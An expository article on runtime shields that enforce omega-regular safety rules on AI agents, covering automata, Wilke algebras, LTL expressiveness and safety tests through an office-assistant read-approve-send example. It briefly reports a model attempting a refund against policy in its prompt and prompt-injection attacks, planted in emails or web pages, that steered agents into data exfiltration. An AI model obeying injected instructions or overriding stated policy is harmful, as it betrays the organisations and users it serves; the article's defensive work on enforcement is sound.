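# Runtime shields for AI agents: enforcing omega-regular safety specifications with finite recognisers

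## What is a runtime shield, and what does it check?

A runtime shield is a component that sits between an AI agent and the environment the agent acts on. It checks each action against a precisely stated rule before the action takes effect, and blocks or replaces any action that would break the rule. The agent may be a controller trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward, or a large language model that uses tools to read files, send email or move money. The environment is everything beyond the shield, including the people who answer the agent's requests.

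Developers also train models to behave safely, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that training only makes unsafe actions less likely, because a model with probabilistic outputs can still produce one. Models can also violate written instructions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, against the shop's policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time, attempted the refund even though the policy was in its prompt. A shield's check does not depend on the model's judgement, so it applies equally to well-behaved and manipulated models.

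### The loop of agent, shield and environment

In each round of the loop, the environment gives the agent an observation, such as a position reading or the text that a tool returned, and the agent proposes an action. The shield checks whether the rule still permits that action, given what has happened so far in the run, and then lets it through, blocks it or substitutes another. The environment reacts to the shield's output. The check has to come before the action because many of these actions can't be undone. For example, an email can't be recalled once it has reached a stranger's inbox, so a monitor that only checks the log afterwards can't prevent the mistake.

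*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two places to put a shield. A post-shield comes after the agent and overwrites its unsafe choices. A pre-shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of all safe actions to choose from. Either works for a drone with four possible moves. A language model can phrase an email in endlessly many ways, so a pre-shield could list the permitted tools but not every safe email. The obvious choice there is a post-shield that checks each proposal as it comes.

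A shield that blocked every action would prevent leaks of private records but would be useless. Designers therefore also require transparency, which means the shield must not alter a run that already obeys the rule. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of such checks for tool-using language models, Ray (2026) requires transparency at every step, so the shield never blocks an action by a compliant agent.

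### Letters, traces and properties

Raw events are too varied to write rules about, so a shield first sorts them into types. A letter is one type of event the shield can tell apart, and the alphabet is the finite set of letters. Take an office assistant that has access to private records and to outgoing email. Four letters are enough for it:

- r: the agent reads a private record
- a: a human gives an approval that clears the data
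- s: the agent sends something outside the organisation
- o: anything else

An email to a client and an upload to a public website both count as s. The labelling function maps real events to letters, and we assume for now that it makes no mistakes. The agent decides whether r or s happens, but not a, because it can only ask for approval and the answer comes from the environment.

A trace is the sequence of letters that one run produces. In the trace r a s, the agent reads a record, a human clears it, and the agent sends it out. A property is the set of infinite traces that obey a rule. This terminology comes from the theory of concurrent programs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) used it for sequences of program states. A program has a property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

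The rule for the office assistant forbids s between an r and the next a. Reading and sending are each acceptable on their own, so a filter that inspects one action at a time cannot detect a violation, which depends on their order. Real attacks on agents can work this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages, so that an agent that reads them makes a series of tool calls that are each ordinary but do harm together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *VIGIL* that planted instructions have extracted corporate data from the deployed products Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce.

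### "Never" and "eventually"

The read-approve-send rule forbids something from ever happening, and any violation of such a rule occurs at an identifiable moment in the run. After r s, no later event can undo the violation, not even an approval. A finite trace is a bad prefix if no continuation of it satisfies the property, and a good prefix otherwise. So r s is a bad prefix and r alone is a good one. A safety property is one for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a finite prefix u such that, for every infinite continuation v, the trace uv is also outside P.

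Other rules require something to happen eventually, such as "after every r, an a eventually comes". Suppose the agent has read a record and a thousand letters have gone by without an approval. The rule has not been violated, since the approval may be the next letter. A property P is a liveness property if every finite prefix u can be extended by some infinite v such that uv lies in P. Here, v can always be an a followed by o forever. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no single action can violate it. This is a problem for a shield, whose main power is to refuse the next action.

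Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, the rule "an approval eventually comes, and nothing goes out before it" has a safety part (no s before the first a) and a liveness part (an a occurs). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Both kinds appear in ordinary company manuals. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a manual for business travel. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it may not book a flight for a route under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops breaks neither rule but never books the trip, so the specification also needs a clause requiring that a successful booking eventually happens.

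### A rule as a finite automaton

To apply the read-approve-send rule, a shield only needs to store whether the agent has read something that nobody has cleared yet, not the whole trace. A deterministic finite automaton formalises this. It has a finite set of states, a start state, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. For a safety property, we also mark some states as safe, and a trace obeys the property if the automaton stays in safe states throughout. The automaton for the office assistant has three states. It starts in clean, and every state except violated is safe.

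| Current state | r (read) | a (approve) | s (send) | o (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | tainted | clean | clean | clean |
| tainted | tainted | clean | violated | tainted |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the trace r a s r s, the first r moves the automaton from clean to tainted, and a moves it back to clean. The first s leaves it in clean, so the agent may send this message. The second r moves it to tainted again, and the last s moves it to violated. The prefix r a s r is good and the full trace is bad, so a shield that follows the table allows the first four actions and blocks the fifth. If the agent then obtains an approval, the automaton returns to clean and the agent may send the blocked message.

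The table also settles some cases that are ambiguous in the English sentence. An approval given before the read does not count, so a r s ends in violated. One approval covers any number of earlier reads, so r r r a s is allowed. The organisation may not want either of these rules, and writing the table is a good way to find out.

The automaton is in state `tainted` after `r` and also after `a s o r o o`. The shield can treat these two histories alike from then on, because any continuation that breaks the rule after one also breaks it after the other. The state is therefore a finite summary of the past, and the shield stores only one of three values even after a run of a million letters.

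In this example the shield can wait until the last moment, because the agent alone decides whether s happens. Other shields must act earlier. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A shield for the car therefore has to keep it out of states from which the fall is unavoidable.

Finite automata can also recognise liveness properties if they use a different test for success. For the rule "after every r, an a eventually comes", the automaton can keep the states clean and tainted, with s leaving the state unchanged. A trace obeys the rule exactly when the automaton is in clean infinitely often. A property of infinite traces is omega-regular if some finite automaton can recognise it, using this more general kind of test if necessary (omega is the usual mathematical symbol for a sequence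 that goes on forever). Finite algebras called omega-semigroups describe the same properties, using a table for multiplying pieces of trace instead of a table of states.

### Why infinite traces, when every run ends?

A property is defined as a set of infinite traces, even though an agent eventually finishes its task or is switched off, mainly because nobody knows the length of a run in advance. The read-approve-send rule should hold for an assistant that stops after five steps and for one that runs for months. A definition over infinite traces covers both without specifying a length.

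Adding a deadline also changes the rule. "After every r, an a comes within a hundred letters" is stricter than the version with "eventually". Someone has to justify the choice of a hundred, and the automaton has to count up to it. The deadline also makes the rule a safety property, because an r followed by a hundred letters with no a is now a bad prefix. Schneider makes the same observation about access to a shared resource in *Enforceable Security Policies*, where the requirement that no user waits forever becomes a safety property only if the wait has a fixed maximum.

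A run that ends can be made infinite by padding. Alpern and Schneider repeat the final state forever, and for the office assistant we can append o's forever. This never makes a compliant run violate the read-approve-send rule, because o never leads to the violated state. Padding does matter for liveness, because a run that stops right after r becomes r o o o ..., which violates "after every r, an a eventually comes". That seems the right verdict on an assistant that quit with an approval outstanding.

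Several recent shields for language-model agents work with finite traces instead. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, a run ends with a call named "done", so "eventually" means "before done". Li and colleagues judge outstanding obligations when the run ends. This is probably the more natural choice for a task with a clear finish, but it is less helpful for an assistant that never reports that it has finished.

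### Where shields come from

The idea began in computer security. In 2000 Schneider defined a class of mechanisms, including firewalls and operating-system kernels, that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. One of his examples, a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file, is a direct forerunner of the office assistant example. His automaton has no letter for approval, so the ban lasts for the rest of the run. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem and colleagues, 2015) brought enforcement to hardware, where halting is not an option because a traffic-light controller, for example, must show something at every moment. An algorithm builds the shield from the rules, and the shield corrects a wrong output in the same time step. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied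 shields to reinforcement-learning agents, both during and after training. Work on language-model agents followed in 2025. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents and checks an agent's actions against them, but it gives the rules learned weights, so its verdict is a thresholded probability. AgentSpec, the system in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), lets each organisation write its own restrictions. Kamath and colleagues check ordering rules, such as "authenticate before accessing data", while the model is still generating the tool call. In October 2026 Anand and colleagues added advice on what the agent should do next, an idea taken from shields for reinforcement learning.

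### How much of the past must a shield store?

A shield has finite memory because the computer it runs on does. Schneider, writing about operating systems and mobile code, concluded that finite storage is "not, in practice, a limitation", because the security policies of real systems needed only modest amounts of it. He also gave an example of a safety property that does need unbounded storage, which requires a variable to equal the sum of all its earlier values at each step.

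A small change turns the office assistant's rule into one of this sort. If each read needs a separate approval, the shield has to count the reads still waiting for clearance, and that number has no upper limit. Ray has a payments assistant with a daily cap on the total it may transfer to any one recipient. To enforce the cap, the shield has to keep a running total for each recipient, and nobody can say beforehand how many recipients there will be. In practice, one might limit the count or the list of recipients and accept that the shield will sometimes block a permitted action. Whether such compromises are tolerable depends on the rules and on how long the agents run, so it remains an open question whether a finite summary of the past is enough to enforce the rules we care about.

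## How does a finite algebra recognise infinite behaviour?

Finite automata and finite algebras both capture exactly the omega-regular properties. An automaton has to start at the beginning of a trace, but an algebra assigns a value to any stretch of it and uses a table to multiply the values of neighbouring stretches. This makes some jobs easier, such as checking the pieces of a long log separately.

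### Building infinite traces from finite ones

A set of finite traces is regular if some finite automaton ends in an accepting state on exactly the traces in the set. A run on an infinite trace has no last state, so the definition for infinite traces builds them from finite ones. For two sets X and Y of finite traces, X·Y^ω is the set of infinite traces made of a member of X followed by infinitely many members of Y, which may all be different. A property is omega-regular if it is a finite union of such sets, where X and Y are regular and contain only non-empty traces. Perrin and Pin (1995), in *Semigroups and automata on infinite words*, note that many authors use this as the definition.

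The read-approve-send rule is a union of two such sets. Let K contain the one-letter traces a, s and o, and every trace that starts with r, continues with any number of r's and o's, and ends with a. Each member of K takes the office assistant's automaton from clean back to clean. The first set contains the runs made up of infinitely many members of K. The second contains the runs made up of finitely many members of K, then an r, then only r's and o's forever. In these runs the agent reads a record that nobody ever clears, and it sends nothing afterwards.

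### Büchi automata and finitely many reads

The automaton for "after every r, an a eventually comes", which has to be in clean infinitely often to accept, is a Büchi automaton, a type that the logician Büchi introduced around 1960. A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting states, and it accepts an infinite trace if some path labelled with that trace begins in an initial state and visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton may be nondeterministic, which means that one state and one letter can lead to several next states. The same trace can then label several paths, and only one of them has to meet the condition.

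Büchi proved that these automata recognise exactly the omega-regular properties. They recognise nothing more because a successful path must visit at least one of the finitely many accepting states, say f, infinitely often. The trace therefore splits into a piece that leads from the start to f and an endless series of pieces that lead from f back to f. Ordinary finite automata recognise the set X of pieces of the first kind and the set Y of pieces of the second, so the trace lies in X·Y^ω.

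A shield needs a deterministic automaton because it must track a single current state as it reads each letter, but some omega-regular properties have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The textbook example is "finitely many b's" over a two-letter alphabet. For the office assistant, an example is the rule that the agent reads only finitely many private records, so from some moment on it reads none.

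A nondeterministic Büchi automaton with two states recognises this rule. It stays in its first state, where every letter is allowed, and at some point moves to an accepting state that has no transition for r. If the agent stops reading, some path makes the move after the last r and succeeds. If the agent keeps reading forever, every path that makes the move gets stuck at the next r. A path succeeds only if no read follows its move, and a shield can't determine in advance whether one will.

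No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise this rule. Suppose one did, and give it an r followed by o's forever. This trace has one read, so the automaton must accept it, which means it reaches an accepting state after some number n₁ of o's. Now replace the rest of the trace from that point with a second r followed by o's forever. Because the automaton is deterministic, it behaves as before up to the second r. It must also accept the new trace, which has two reads, so it reaches an accepting state again after a further n₂ o's. Repeating this step forever gives a trace with infinitely many reads on which the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often, so it accepts a trace that breaks the rule.

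Muller automata avoid the problem with a different acceptance condition. The designer lists some sets of states, and the automaton accepts a trace if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on the list. For "finitely many reads", two states are enough. The automaton is in "reading" if the last letter was r and in "idle" otherwise, and the only set on the list is {idle}. By McNaughton's theorem, every omega-regular property has a deterministic Muller automaton. Equivalently, every omega-regular property can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from finitely many properties that have deterministic Büchi automata. For example, "finitely many reads" is the negation of "infinitely many reads", which has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

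An organisation can therefore combine omega-regular rules with "and", "or" and "not", and the result is still omega-regular. However, making an automaton deterministic can require many more states. The best construction that Perrin and Pin describe, due to Safra, turns a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic Muller automaton with up to roughly n^n states. Many recent papers instead use parity automata, which have a number on each state and accept a trace if the highest number that keeps recurring is even. Berthé, Karimov and Vahanwala (2025) point out in *Automata on S-adic words* that deterministic parity automata also recognise exactly the omega-regular properties.

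### Multiplying pieces of a trace

A semigroup is a set with an associative product, which means that (xy)z = x(yz) for all x, y and z. The non-empty finite traces form a semigroup in which the product of two traces is one written after the other. A morphism is a map φ between semigroups such that φ(uv) = φ(u)φ(v) for all u and v. A morphism on traces is determined by its values on single letters, because the value of a longer trace is the product of the values of its letters.

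Every deterministic automaton defines a morphism of this kind. It maps each finite trace to a function on states, which gives the state where the automaton ends up from each starting state. In the read-approve-send automaton, the violated state always leads to itself, so we only need to record where the trace leads from clean and tainted.

| Element | From clean | From tainted | Another trace with this value |
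|---|---|---|---|
| o | clean | tainted | o o |
| r | tainted | tainted | a r |
| a | clean | clean | r a |
| s | clean | violated | s a |
| sr | tainted | violated | s r o |
| 0 | violated | violated | r s |

The letters supply four of the functions. The trace s r gives a fifth, and r s gives a sixth that sends everything to violated. The sixth is a zero, since multiplying it by anything gives zero again. The multiplication table below shows that longer traces produce no new functions. The entry in row x and column y is xy.

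| · | o | r | a | s | sr | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o** | o | r | a | s | sr | 0 |
| **r** | r | r | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | a | r | a | a | r | 0 |
| **s** | s | sr | s | s | sr | 0 |
| **sr** | sr | sr | s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the factors matters. The product a·s is a, because an approval makes the send harmless whatever happened before. But s·a is s, because an approval after the send is too late if the agent was already tainted.

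Nine functions on the three states map violated to itself, so three of them never occur. One swaps clean and tainted, and the other two send clean to violated but don't send tainted there. Any of the three would leave an agent with no uncleared reads worse off than an agent with some, and nothing in the rule has that effect.

### Adding infinite traces

An omega-semigroup extends a semigroup so that it also covers infinite traces. Perrin and Pin define it as a pair of sets, S_f for the values of finite traces and S_ω for the values of infinite ones, with three operations:

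- a product of two elements of S_f
- a mixed product, which puts an element of S_f in front of an element of S_ω
- an infinite product, which turns an endless sequence of elements of S_f into an element of S_ω

All three operations must be associative, meaning that regrouping the factors never changes the result. A morphism of omega-semigroups preserves all three. A finite omega-semigroup recognises a property if there is a morphism φ from traces to the omega-semigroup and a subset P of S_ω such that an infinite trace obeys the property exactly when φ maps it into P.

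In the office example, the value of an infinite trace is the set of states from which it is safe. The three possible values are "both" (safe from clean and tainted), "clean only" and "neither". No trace is safe from tainted only, because a clean agent may do anything a tainted one may do. The assistant starts in clean, so P contains "both" and "clean only". For each element x, the next table gives the value of x repeated forever, written x^ω, and the results of putting x in front of an infinite trace.

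| x | x^ω | x · both | x · clean only | x · neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | both | both | clean only | neither |
| r | both | both | neither | neither |
| a | both | both | both | neither |
| s | clean only | clean only | clean only | neither |
| sr | neither | clean only | neither | neither |
| 0 | neither | neither | neither | neither |

An agent that alternates between sending and reading forever has the trace (sr)^ω. Its first message is harmless because it has read nothing yet, but its second breaks the rule because it has read a record by then. The algebra gives the same result without stepping through the states. By associativity, sr·sr = s·(rs)·r = s·0·r = 0, so repeating sr forever is the same as repeating 0 forever, and the value is "neither".

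This table has no entries for the infinite product, although the definition requires that operation. Listing them would take a row for every infinite sequence of elements, and even two elements form uncountably many such sequences. Wilke proved that for finite sets, a table with the column x^ω is enough to determine every infinite product. A Wilke algebra therefore has the product, the mixed product and the operation x^ω, and it must satisfy two equations besides associativity. One is x(yx)^ω = (xy)^ω, since both sides describe x y x y x y.... The other is (x^n)^ω = x^ω for every n ≥ 1, since repeating a block forever is the same as repeating n copies of it forever.

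A computer can store a finite Wilke algebra. In *Generalised Quantifiers Based on Rabin-Mostowski Index* by Kuperberg, Niwiński and colleagues (2026), the input to an algorithm is the list of the algebra's elements with the multiplication tables. A single algebra can serve several rules at once, with a separate accepted set P for each.

### Why "repeat forever" is enough

A table for repetition can determine the value even of traces that never repeat. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem. If we colour every pair of natural numbers with one of finitely many colours, the theorem guarantees an infinite set of numbers in which all pairs have the same colour.

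Given an infinite trace and a morphism φ into a finite semigroup, we colour each pair of positions i < j with the value under φ of the piece of trace that starts at i and stops just before j. The semigroup is finite, so there are finitely many colours, and Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite sequence of positions k₀ < k₁ < k₂ < … such that the piece between any two of them has the same value, e. The piece from k₀ to k₂ is the piece from k₀ to k₁ followed by the piece from k₁ to k₂. All three have value e, so ee = e. An element with this property is called idempotent.

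Let p be the value of the part of the trace before k₀, and let x = pe, which is the value of everything before k₁. (If nothing comes before k₀, let x = e.) Since ee = e, we have xe = pee = pe = x. The value of the whole trace is the product x·e·e·e…. Perrin and Pin call a pair (x, e) with these two properties, ee = e and xe = x, a linked pair. To find the value of the trace, we look up e^ω in the repetition table and then x·e^ω in the table for the mixed product.

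The same trace can be cut in different ways, but Perrin and Pin show that its value does not depend on the choice of linked pair. For instance, moving every cut a few letters to the right replaces e = yz with e′ = zy and x with x′ = xy. Since y(zy)^ω = (yz)^ω, the value stays the same: x′(e′)^ω = xy(zy)^ω = x(yz)^ω = xe^ω. Perrin and Pin call such pairs conjugate.

Suppose the office assistant handles one record after another with longer and longer pauses, so that its trace is r a s o, then r a s o o, then r a s o o o, and so on. The trace never becomes periodic, but each block has the value r·a·s·o = a, so the linked pair is (a, a) and the value is a·a^ω, which is "both". For (sr)^ω, each group of four letters has the value 0, so the linked pair is (0, 0). The six-element algebra has five idempotents (o, r, a, s and 0) and sixteen linked pairs, and every infinite run of the assistant falls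 under one of those pairs.

Among these sixteen, the value is "neither" only when the first element of the pair is 0, so any violation already shows up in a finite piece. This is because the rule is a safety property, and generalising the observation gives an algebraic test for safety. Other rules depend only on the part that repeats. Blumensath's *Recognisability and Algebras of Infinite Trees* gives a small example, the property "infinitely many a's". A finite trace has the value 1 if it contains an a and 0 otherwise, and the product of two values is their maximum. An infinite product is 1 if infinitely many of its factors are 1 and 0 otherwise, and adding a finite piece at the front does not change it. The algebra recognises "infinitely many a's" with P = {1} and "finitely many a's" with P = {0}. The second property has no deterministic Büchi automaton.

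### Finite algebras recognise exactly the omega-regular properties

The central theorem is that a property is omega-regular if and only if some finite omega-semigroup recognises it. Bojańczyk's *Monoids are equivalent to automata* gives a short proof of both directions.

Suppose first that a finite omega-semigroup recognises the property. The finite traces with a given value x form a regular set L_x, since an automaton can use the elements of the semigroup as its states and multiply the current state by the value of each new letter. By the Ramsey argument, the infinite traces with value m are the union of the sets L_x·(L_e)^ω for which x·e^ω = m. There are finitely many pairs (x, e), so this is a finite union of sets of the form X·Y^ω, where X and Y are regular.

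If a Büchi automaton recognises the property, the value of a finite trace has an entry for each pair of states p and q. The entry records whether there is no path from p to q labelled by the trace, a path but none through an accepting state, or a path through an accepting state. A function on states isn't enough, because one letter may lead to several states and because it matters whether a path goes through an accepting state. Perrin and Pin write the entries as −∞, 0 and 1 in a square matrix and define a multiplication under which the matrix of uv is the product of the matrices of u and v. The value of an infinite trace is the set of states from which it has a successful path.

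An infinite trace of the form uv^ω, which does u once and then repeats v forever, is called ultimately periodic. Chernev, Hansen and Kupke (2024) recall in *Dual Adjunction Between Ω-Automata and Wilke Algebra Quotients* that such traces are enough to identify an omega-regular property. If two omega-regular properties differ, the traces on which they disagree also form an omega-regular property. Since this property is not empty, it contains a non-empty set X·Y^ω, and picking one u from X and one v from Y gives an ultimately periodic trace on which the two properties disagree. So if two departments write the same policy separately and their versions differ, we can always show them a finite counterexample, consisting of something that happens once and something that repeats.

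### Checking a log in pieces

An algebra lets us evaluate parts of a log separately and then combine the results, whereas an automaton has to read the log in order because its state at any point depends on everything before it. Suppose three servers hold consecutive parts of the assistant's log, with r a on the first, s r on the second and s on the third. Each server multiplies its own letters and reports one element, giving a, sr and s. Then a·sr = r and r·s = 0, so the combined log violates the rule. Combining the last two elements first also gives 0, because sr·s = 0 and a·0 = 0.

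None of the three parts breaks the rule when it starts from the clean state, so checking each part separately would have missed the violation. The second server could also run the automaton from every possible starting state and report where each run ends. That list of end states is the element sr, so the server would still be using the algebra.

Grouping also helps when someone corrects a log. Suppose an auditor has stored the products of neighbouring letters, then the products of neighbouring pairs, and so on up to the product of the whole log. If one event out of a million has the wrong letter, the auditor needs only about twenty multiplications to update the result, because only the products that contain that event change. All of this assumes that each part covers an unbroken stretch of the trace and that the order of the parts is known. If two servers recorded events from the same minutes,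 someone has to merge their entries by time before multiplying.

### The smallest algebra for a rule

The algebra also provides a standard form for a rule, which states alone do not always provide. Merging histories that allow the same continuations gives the smallest automaton for the read-approve-send rule. But *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) shows that this method fails for the property "infinitely many a's". Every finite history allows the same continuations, so merging leaves one state, but an automaton needs two to recognise the property. The paper also shows that uncountably many properties have only one class of histories, so the classes give very little information about the rule.

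The algebra uses a stricter test. It merges two finite traces u and v only if replacing one with the other never changes the verdict, whether the trace occurs once, as in xuyz^ω, or in a block that repeats forever, as in x(uy)^ω. The repeating case separates a from o in "infinitely many a's", because a^ω satisfies the property and o^ω does not. Arnold proved that this test gives a smallest recognising algebra, called the syntactic omega-semigroup, for every omega-regular property. The office algebra, with six elements for finite traces and three for infinite ones, is already the smallest for its rule.

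### The price is size

The algebra records what a piece of trace does from every state, so it can be much larger than the automaton. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) describes the functions that finite inputs induce on a machine's states as a subset of all functions from states to states, of which there are n^n for n states. For three states the limit is 27, and the office algebra needs only six, but for ten states the limit is ten billion. The limit can be reached with as few as three letters, one that rotates all the states, one that swaps two and one that merges two.

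The bound is larger for a Büchi automaton. A matrix for n states has n² entries with three possible values each, so there are up to 3^(n²) matrices. With ten states that is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. The actual number can be far smaller than these bounds. Perrin and Pin work through an automaton with two states, for which the bound is 81, and find that only five matrices occur. The smallest algebra for the same property has four elements for finite traces. A rule with ten states may also have a small algebra, but the designer has to compute it to find out.

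### Why shields run automata

A shield that runs alongside an agent only needs to track the state reached from clean, because every run starts there and the shield observes every action in order. The six elements then reduce to three states: o, a and s leave the agent clean, r and sr leave it tainted, and 0 means a violation. Storing the full element would also record what happens to runs that start in tainted, which is unnecessary because no run starts there.

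No published shield appears to store a Wilke algebra at run time. Diekert and colleagues define a runtime monitor as a deterministic finite automaton, with one state for "violated whatever happens next" and another for "satisfied whatever happens next". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) also describes its monitors for AI systems as automata. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a map from each state to the actions allowed there. Ray's list of guardrails built for language-model agents includes special-purpose rule languages, constraint solvers, guard code written by a language model and interceptors for tool calls, but no algebraic recogniser. The algebra is useful before deployment, for analysing a specification, and afterwards, for checking logs.

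### Which rules fit into linear temporal logic?

Many tools, including some shields for language-model agents, accept rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine statements about the current letter with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The read-approve-send rule is easy to express in LTL: always, if r occurs, then s does not occur until a has occurred, and if a never occurs, then neither does s. But LTL can't express every omega-regular property, so it helps to test whether it can express a rule before trying to write the formula.

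The test uses the powers of each element in the smallest algebra. Because the algebra is finite, the powers of an element x must eventually repeat. They either settle on a single value, so that x^n = x^(n+1) for some n, or cycle through two or more values forever. An algebra is aperiodic if the powers of every finite-trace element settle. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, list aperiodicity among several equivalent descriptions of what LTL can express. Another is that the property has a counter-free automaton, in which no block of letters, when repeated, takes the automaton through a cycle of different states. *FO-definable transformations of infinite strings* (2016) proves a similar equivalence for Muller automata.

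The office algebra passes the test for aperiodicity. Five of its elements are idempotent, so their powers never change, and the powers of sr are sr, 0, 0 and so on. The test should use the smallest algebra, because a larger one might contain a cycle unrelated to the rule. For example, if a programmer made the automaton also track whether the number of events so far is odd or even, the rule would stay the same, but the automaton's algebra would no longer be aperiodic.

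The standard failing case is "a at every even step", with anything allowed at the odd steps. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that temporal logic can't express some properties that are easy to write as regular expressions, and this is the best-known one. An automaton for it needs the states "odd step next", "even step next" and "violated". The letter a swaps the two unviolated states, so a, aa, aaa and so on keep alternating between two values.

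A general version of Wolper's result, stated by Boker and colleagues, also shows directly why no formula expresses the rule. A formula with temporal operators nested at most n deep can't distinguish uv^i t from uv^j t when i and j are both larger than n. Let u be empty, let v be a, and let t be an o followed by a's forever. The only o in the trace a^i t is at step i + 1, so the trace breaks the rule when i is odd and obeys it when i is even. Any formula gives the same verdict for all i larger than its nesting depth, so no formula expresses the rule.

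Such rules come up in practice. Suppose the organisation spot-checks outgoing messages by requiring that every tenth one comes directly after an approval. A shield enforcing this must count messages modulo ten, so the algebra contains a cycle of length ten. An automaton with about twenty states is enough, but no LTL formula expresses the rule. Wolper solved this problem by extending temporal logic with operators based on grammars, which let it express everything that regular expressions can.

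Even when an LTL formula exists, it may be very long. Boker and colleagues gave what they believe to be the first elementary upper bound (one built from a fixed number of exponentials) on translating deterministic counter-free automata to LTL. Their bound on the formula's length is triply exponential in the size of the automaton, though small rules such as read-approve-send have short formulas. Translating a formula into a deterministic automaton can require a doubly exponential number of states. If a rule began as a table of states, it is usually safer to give the shield that table than to translate it into a formula that the tool will turn back into an automaton.

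## Which specifications can be enforced by refusing actions?

A shield that can only refuse actions, and that must leave compliant runs unchanged, can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce every safety property, because some events happen whether or not the shield permits them.

### Safety properties are closed sets

Safety properties are the closed sets in the topology where two infinite traces are close if they share a long prefix. A trace t is a limit of a property P if every finite prefix of t is also a prefix of some trace in P, and P is closed if it contains all its limits. The limits of P are the traces with no bad prefix, so P is closed exactly when every trace outside it has a bad prefix, which is the definition of safety.

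The property "an approval eventually comes" is not closed. It contains the traces a o o o …, o a o o …, o o a o … and so on, with the approval one step later each time. These traces agree with o o o … on longer and longer prefixes, so their limit is o o o …, which has no approval and is therefore outside the property.

Adding the missing limits to P gives its closure, the smallest safety property that contains P. If P is a liveness property, its closure is the set of all traces, because every finite trace can be continued to a member of P. Alpern and Schneider use the closure to split any property P into a safety part and a liveness part. Let S be the closure of P, and let L consist of P and every trace outside S. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace u has a continuation in L: some continuation lies in P if u is a good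 prefix, and every continuation lies outside S if u is a bad prefix.

For the rule "an approval eventually comes, and nothing goes out before it", S is "no s before the first a", which includes the runs in which the agent waits forever and sends nothing. L is "an a or an s eventually occurs". This is slightly weaker than the obvious "an a occurs", but either one gives the original rule when combined with S.

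Combining safety properties with "and" or "or" gives another safety property, but combining liveness properties with "and" may not give a liveness property. For example, "from some point on, the agent only reads" and "from some point on, the agent never reads" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties if the alphabet has at least two letters. Two rules without bad prefixes can therefore combine into a rule with bad prefixes, so an organisation should classify its specification as a whole and not rule by rule.

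### An algebraic test for safety

A finite calculation shows whether an omega-regular property is closed. Pin's *Positive Varieties and Infinite Words* adds an order to the syntactic omega-semigroup, the smallest algebra that recognises the property. Here u ≤ v means that replacing v with u never turns a compliant trace into a violation, even when v is part of a block that repeats forever, so smaller elements are safer. In the office algebra, the values of infinite traces are ordered "both" ≤ "clean only" ≤ "neither".

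Pin's theorem states that an omega-regular property is closed exactly when

x^ω ≤ x^π·y·z^ω

for all finite-trace elements x, y and z. As before, x^ω is x repeated forever. The symbol x^π stands for the one idempotent among the powers of x, which is the value of x repeated a suitable finite number of times.

The right side describes a run that repeats x many times, does y, and then repeats z forever. The left side describes a run that repeats x forever. The inequality means that, after any prefix, the run on the left is compliant if the run on the right is. This holds for every closed property, because x^π is the value of arbitrarily long repetitions of x, so the run that repeats x forever is a limit of compliant runs. If a property is not closed, its missing limits form a non-empty omega-regular set, so one of them has the form uv^ω. Every prefix of this trace has a compliant continuation,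 which we can choose to be ultimately periodic. The inequality then fails when x is the value of v.

The read-approve-send rule passes the test. The table lists both sides for each x, with every value the right side can take as y and z vary.

| x | x^ω | x^π | Possible values of x^π·y·z^ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | both | o | both, clean only, neither |
| r | both | r | both, neither |
| a | both | a | both, neither |
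| s | clean only | s | clean only, neither |
| sr | neither | 0 | neither |
| 0 | neither | 0 | neither |

In every row, the value of x^ω is at least as safe as anything in the last column. The row for sr shows why the test must use x^π rather than x. An agent may send and read once and then behave well, so sr·both is "clean only", which is safer than (sr)^ω. Two rounds of sr already break the rule, and (sr)^π reflects this.

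The rule "every read is eventually followed by an erase" does not satisfy the condition. Let e stand for erasing a record, and choose x = r and y = z = e. Two reads in a row affect this rule in the same way as one, so r^π = r. The left side is then the value of r r r …, which violates the rule, and the right side is the value of r e e e …, which obeys it.

Pin also shows that the reversed inequality characterises the complements of safety properties, in which every compliant trace has a finite prefix that guarantees compliance. An example is "an approval eventually comes", since the first approval guarantees compliance.

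### An automaton for the good prefixes

A shield needs an automaton that recognises the good prefixes, and we can build one from any Büchi automaton for the property. First we delete every state from which no path visits accepting states infinitely often, because no accepting run passes through such a state. Then we read the trace and track the set of states the automaton could be in. A finite trace is a bad prefix exactly when this set is empty. Schneider's security automata also reject their input when this set becomes empty.

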